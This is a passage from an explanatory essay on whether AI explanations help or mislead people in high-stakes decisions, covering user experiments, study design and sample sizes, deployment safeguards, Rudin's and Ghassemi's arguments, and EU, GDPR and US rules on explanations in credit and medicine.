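A developer who ran only the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance between the explanations, but the choice of explanation mattered when people made real decisions and the AI was wrong. Asking those people which explanation they preferred would have misled the developer even more, since most chose the ingredients version and 65 per cent trusted it more. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

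They suspect that ingredient lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the AI's answer without checking when they could. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them read more carefully, which would mean that thinking aloud, a standard interview method, can change the behaviour it is meant to record.

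The decision experiment also included 18 people who had no AI and 19 who had only its advice. Accuracy was 46 per cent without AI, 68 per cent with advice and 74 per cent with explanations added (p = .02). The test behind that p-value appears to treat each person's 24 answers as independent, which would overstate how much evidence a group of 19 provides. The paper doesn't report how the advice-only group did when the AI was wrong, so it's unclear whether the 48 per cent with ingredient lists is worse than the result with no explanation.

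Prediction tasks are still useful. If people can't predict a model's behavior even when they have to study its explanations, they are unlikely to understand the model better when they are free to ignore the explanations. Success on the task shows only that people can get the information from the explanations if they look for it.

Self-reports are weaker evidence of accuracy. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59 per cent of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 and 37 per cent of people in the two groups that predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance when heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly hardly at all when they were not. The ratings were therefore least informative when heatmaps contained errors, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

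Measures of trust have a similar problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on an AI had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed it, which accounts for under a fifth of the variation. People can also follow an AI often without following it at the right times. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones, so the misleading explanations would score higher on a trust questionnaire.

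### A study that could detect harm

A study of wrong explanations needs a model whose reasons are beyond dispute, such as the lender's scoring table. Participants could play loan officers and predict whether customers will repay. The researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

1. no AI
2. the AI's advice only
3. advice with the true reason for it
4. advice with a false reason

In the last three groups, the advice should be right for some customers and wrong for others, so that accurate and false explanations each appear with both right and wrong advice. A fifth group could get false explanations only occasionally, as real users would.

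Researchers should report participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because a combined figure depends on the proportion of each that the researchers chose. They can then classify reliance using the four-way scheme of Morrison and colleagues. This requires each participant to answer once before seeing the AI's advice, which may make people less inclined to follow it. Asking only a random half of participants for a first answer would show how large this effect is.

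A few days later, all participants should judge new customers without help. Twenty or more cases would be far better than the six in the architecture experiment. That session should also include tasks that depend on the reason itself, such as predicting the model's decisions and telling a refused customer what to change.

The number of participants should follow from the comparison between false reasons and advice only. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

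n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. The architecture experiment implies an SD of about 15 points.

| Difference from advice only | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 140 |
| 3 points | 390 |

Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group. With a one-sided test and their more cautious estimate of the spread, that is enough to detect a fall of 8.6 points. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. An experiment of that size, split into four groups, could detect a difference of about seven points, so it would usually miss a real but smaller harm.

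Detecting harm from wrong advice takes more people, because each person sees fewer such cases. If each person sees five and people get half of them right on average, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and detecting a five-point difference takes over 300 people per group. Ten cases per person would roughly halve the number of people needed, as long as people don't differ much in ability. Making the AI wrong more often would also provide more cases per person, but participants may notice and stop following its advice.

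The researchers should also state in advance the largest harm they would ignore. Otherwise a non-significant result will look like proof of safety. With a one-sided test, each group needs about 310 people to rule out a three-point loss if the true loss is zero.

A study of this size is affordable with members of the public. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for an estimated 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,200 people would cost £3,600 before fees. Recruiting 390 radiologists for each group would be much harder. Of the 22 reviewed experiments, 20 used lay people. With specialists, each person could see some cases with advice only and others with explanations, as in the chest X-ray study. This takes fewer people because it compares each doctor with herself, but one absurd explanation may make her doubt the sound ones that follow.

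## Limiting harm in medicine, credit and other high-stakes decisions

A hospital or lender that cannot guarantee right explanations still has to decide whether to show the ones it has. Suppose a right explanation raises people's accuracy by G points compared with advice alone, a wrong one lowers it by L points, and an explanation is right with probability q. The break-even reasoning for right and wrong advice applies here too: on average, showing the explanation raises accuracy only if

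q > L / (G + L)

In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, G was 4.6 points and L was 1.9, so q has to exceed about 0.29. With those figures, software whose explanations were wrong 70 per cent of the time would still help people slightly more than it harmed them.

That threshold is too uncertain to base a policy on. The 1.9-point loss was not distinguishable from zero, and if the true loss were 9 points, which is near the edge of the confidence interval, the threshold would be 0.66. The 4.6-point gain is also uncertain, because the paper's pairwise tests all involve the group with wrong explanations and none of them covers that gain.

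If correct explanations bring no gain, the threshold becomes 1 and the rule is to show no explanations, because they could only do harm. The trial with 111 medical students looks like such a case, but its control group had no AI, so it cannot be used to estimate G or L.

The architecture figures also cover only correct advice. A hospital would have to average G and L over correct and incorrect advice, in the proportions its own software produces. It would also have to estimate q, which the usual test scores don't provide. A deletion score of 0.8, for example, does not mean that 80 per cent of the explanations are correct.

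Accuracy is the wrong unit for measuring how an explanation affects the lender's customer. A right reason could help her get a loan and a wrong one could waste months of her effort, so G and L are both much larger than a few percentage points.

### Withholding explanations that fail a test

One way to raise q is to test each explanation and show only those that pass. Suppose 70 per cent of explanations are right, and the test passes 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 88 per cent, of the explanations people see will be right. How much this helps depends on how harmful wrong explanations are. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with advice alone when G is 4.6 points.

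| | Show everything | Show only what passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations cost 1.9 points | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Wrong explanations cost 9 points | +0.5 | +2.1 |

If wrong explanations do little harm, the filter achieves almost nothing, because it also discards some right ones.

The choice of test matters more than its error rates. A filter based on how sensible an explanation sounds would remove the heatmap that highlights a hospital's label, the one explanation that would have exposed the faulty model. In a chest X-ray study, Kayser and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, a poor explanation sometimes helped doctors notice the error. Software that silently hides poor explanations would leave those doctors with a wrong diagnosis and no explanation. It would be safer to tell them that the explanation failed a check, or to withhold the diagnosis too, but this is a guess about how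 doctors would react, because there is little evidence from real users of filtered explanations.

The lender is in an easier position because it can test the claim in its letter exactly, by rerunning its model with the stated reason removed and seeing whether the decision changes. If the reason fails this test, the lender may have to find the right one rather than withhold it, because the law often requires lenders to give a reason.

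### Showing disagreement and uncertainty

Software could also run several explanation methods and warn the user when they disagree. But the methods disagree so often that users would soon ignore the warning. Even when the methods agree, they may share a flaw.

The nearest evidence on how people use such signals comes from an experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Car buyers ignored conflicts between the AI's two separate conclusions but took agreement as reassurance. The AI gave them two pieces of advice rather than two explanations, but there's little reason to expect people to use heatmaps any better. Disagreement is more useful to developers, who can run the model again on the specific question.

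Stating uncertainty has worked better. In earlier experiments, openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on language models. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also helps to explain where the uncertainty comes from. Their experiment, *Show me the evidence*, is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

The study's 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict of true or false on each claim and how certain it was, as a percentage. They could use the verdict or call for more research. One group also read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a contradiction between two documents. Another group read ordinary reasons for the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict.

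| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts (p = .164), whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. Over-reliance was lower with these explanations, but not significantly, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

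All three groups saw the percentage, so this does not show that stating uncertainty is useless. The percentage had a clear effect: people used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts, so verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right.

A hospital that displays such a number should therefore check that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the diagnoses marked "80 per cent" are right. The hospital should also check that people can interpret the number. One verdict in the experiment was "False, with 31% certainty", which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true.

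Uncertainty about the advice is also different from uncertainty about the explanation. A developer can put an error bar on a LIME score, but it would reflect only the random sampling, not whether the score's sign would change with a different neighbourhood.

Access to the evidence may have mattered more than any of the explanations. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, where the evidence was behind links, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen presumably makes checking easier. It also helps that fact-checkers can read the evidence for a claim, whereas doctors have no document that settles whether a shadow on a scan is pneumonia. Explanations appear to have replaced some of the checking, since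 people without one were far more likely to open both documents for every claim.

### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Some systems make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and two colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked them least.

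Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions, because people who have committed to an answer may also reject more right advice. If the decision is yes or no and the advice is right 75 per cent of the time, asking for a first answer improves accuracy only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than three times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice. In the Eurovision experiment, people who had already chosen hardly changed their answers, even when the AI was right.

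The method suits a radiologist who has a queue of scans and is used to working as a second reader. It works poorly in emergencies, and it does not help a lender's customers, who only receive the decision.

### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals and lenders already track outcomes, which helps them find wrong predictions but rarely wrong explanations. To monitor explanations, they have to test a sample of them. If 5 per cent of the lender's letters give a reason that made no difference to the decision, a random sample of 59 letters has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the lender tests 300 randomly chosen letters and finds none, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

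The lender has to draw a new sample after every update, since retraining can change which of two correlated features a model relies on. It should also sample separately from groups that might get worse explanations, such as people with thin credit files, because an overall error rate of 1 per cent could hide a much higher rate among them.

The check is less conclusive for language models and image classifiers, because the tests measure an explanation's accuracy only indirectly. A hospital can still use a fixed test to detect change. If its software's explanations fail the test more often than they did at installation, something about the model, the patients or the equipment has changed, and the hospital should find out what.

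### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All of these safeguards leave the explanation separate from the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions this separation is the original mistake. In her best-known statement of the case, from 2019, she first argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches a model's decisions 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

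An explanation can also match a model's decisions but describe reasoning the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model, found that race contributed to the scores, and accused it of bias. Rudin objects that they had explained their approximation rather than COMPAS itself. COMPAS might depend on age in a way that a straight line cannot capture, and the resulting error could look like an effect of race. The formula is secret, so outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

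Her second claim is that people often give up interpretability without gaining accuracy. She finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data is a table of meaningful features. On data from Florida, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative she offers would require companies selling black boxes to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

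The argument is strongest for credit, where lenders use exactly this kind of data and, as the lender's table shows, decisions are much easier to explain. Decisions based on images are harder to explain. Even with MedicalPatchNet, a doctor can follow the model's reasoning only down to the level of individual squares of the image.

Critics also doubt that "interpretable" is a stable category. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) point out in *To explain or not to explain?* that a regression or a decision tree is readable only while it stays small and uses inputs that people understand. A scoring table with 400 lines meets the definition of interpretable, but most loan officers could not follow it.

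People misread simple models too. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from what made those apartments unusual.

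This weakens the claim that readable models make their users safer, but most of Rudin's argument still holds. Her main concern is that an explanation should be true, and a scoring table accurately describes the model even if a loan officer misreads it. An auditor with enough time can find the address rule in the table, but she may never find it if all she has is a black box and a set of letters about missed payments.

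### Ghassemi's case for validation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that post-hoc explanations are unreliable in medicine. They recommended that doctors rely on thorough validation of a model instead of explanations of its predictions for individual patients. Doctors could treat a diagnostic model like paracetamol, which they prescribe because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, although its mechanism is only partly understood.

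The three researchers object to explaining single cases because it leaves an interpretability gap, in which the doctor has to supply the reason why the model relied on the area the heatmap highlights. She will tend to assume that it relied on the same features she would have, so she takes the heatmap as confirming her view whatever the model was doing. They still see a use for explanations when developers look for faults across many cases.

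Later experiments mostly support their scepticism. Heatmaps hardly protected clinicians from biased models in the *JAMA* study, and adding heatmaps to advice changed little in the better imaging studies. Validation would also have caught the model that reads the hospital's label, if someone had tested it at a hospital that prints a different label.

Validating a system's accuracy does not ensure that people will act on its output. Amann and colleagues describe software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about three-quarters of these cases, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions, so a faster alert could save lives. On recorded calls, the software found more cases than dispatchers did, and found them sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the software did not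 recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than those without it. Although they knew how well it had performed, they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

The paper suggests that the dispatchers lacked trust in the software, partly because it gave no reasons. That is possible, but nobody tested a version that gave reasons, and the paper also offers another explanation. Fewer than 1 per cent of calls involve a cardiac arrest. If the software wrongly flagged just 3 per cent of the other calls, it would raise about three false alarms for every real arrest, and dispatchers would learn to discount its alarms. Reading an explanation would also take time during an urgent call.

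Ghassemi and her colleagues could reply that the trial was itself a validation, and that it correctly showed the software did not help. The lesson would then be to validate the person and the software together. This reply is fair and applies equally to software with explanations.

A more basic limit of validation is that it measures only how often a model is right. A hospital needs to know that before buying a model, but a loan applicant can't learn from it why she was refused or what she could change. A model that performs well on average can also perform badly for patients unlike those in the trial, and a doctor can't tell from the average whether her patient is one of them. Explanations have not proved good at warning doctors of this either, but stating which patients the trial included would help somewhat.

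### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets three kinds of duty that people often run together, and they apply from different dates.

General transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, they cover products that interact with users, generate content or assess emotions, whether or not the product counts as high-risk. They require companies to disclose that AI is involved, but not to explain its output.

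The duties relevant to advice take effect later. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that explains the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives credit scoring as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of regulated products.

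These articles require proof that the advice is accurate but set no equivalent requirement for explanations, so a provider could document its error rate in detail and still supply untested heatmaps. Technical standards might fill the gap, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their release.

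The current text of the AI Act's right to an explanation, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Medical devices fall outside Annex III, so a patient generally has no such right when a decision is based on a diagnostic program.

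The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The article may have little effect yet, because it depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could indefinitely deny the Article 86 right to customers of a lender that keeps using an old, unchanged model. A court might interpret the Act more favourably to the customer.

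The text does not explicitly require the explanation to be faithful, though it is hard to see how a false one could be meaningful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would rule out the letter about the missed payment, since she could only have challenged the wrong reason.

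### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical impact. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025.

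The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk, and she asked how it had reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but not to give her a complex formula.

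The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. This rules out generic reasons that would suit any refused applicant, and plausible reasons that the model did not use. The court's suggestion also matches what the lender can test most easily.

Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the model, at least in disputes that reach the authority or court. The ruling doesn't require a company to prove to each applicant that its explanation is accurate.

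### US credit refusals

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons, and the lender cannot simply cite internal policy or a failure to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose them even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as a short address history, relates to creditworthiness.

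Lenders therefore have an explicit duty to give accurate reasons, but the commentary does not prescribe a single method for choosing them, and the method can determine which reason the customer receives. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the customer scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed.

| | Risk points above the average applicant | Risk points above applicants who just passed |
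|---|---|---|
| Short address history | 4 | 40 |
| Missed payment | 4.5 | 0 |
| High debt | 4.5 | 0 |

The left-hand column uses the same mix of applicants as the earlier SHAP example. The right-hand column compares her with accepted applicants who scored 20, the highest score the lender accepts. A lender that used the left-hand column and listed two reasons would name the missed payment and the debt, and leave out the only factor that mattered. It would have followed an approved method, but arguably it would have broken another part of the same commentary, which forbids leaving out a principal reason.

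The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came closest to requiring lenders to prove that their explanations are accurate. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, it said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A circular doesn't bind lenders as the regulation does, and the bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, so this statement is better read as a view of what accuracy requires than as a settled duty.

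### Medical devices

In American medical-device law, explanations matter mainly because they can help exempt software from regulation. Software that supports a doctor's decision is not classed as a device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. In its guidance on this exemption, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads X-rays is a device however good its explanations are.

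The FDA looks for evidence that medical devices are safe and perform well. The transparency principles it published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts list a device's logic among the things to communicate "when available". Ghassemi and her colleagues would probably approve of these priorities. But a manufacturer that adds a heatmap to a well-validated device may never be asked whether the heatmap is accurate.

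| | Requires an explanation? | Requires an accurate one? | Requires proof of its accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general transparency duties | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Only information for interpreting the output | Not expressly | No, only for the advice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | By implication | No |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Yes | Yes | Not routinely, but authorities and courts can check |
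| US Regulation B | Yes | Yes | No set test |
| US medical-device rules | Only to qualify for the exemption | Not expressly | No, only for the device's performance |

NIST's Explanation Accuracy principle is voluntary and has no test attached. It would fill the right-hand column if a regulator adopted it and added a test. Credit would be the easiest place to start. A regulator could require lenders to rerun a sample of refused applications, changing the factors they gave as reasons, and report how often the decision changed.
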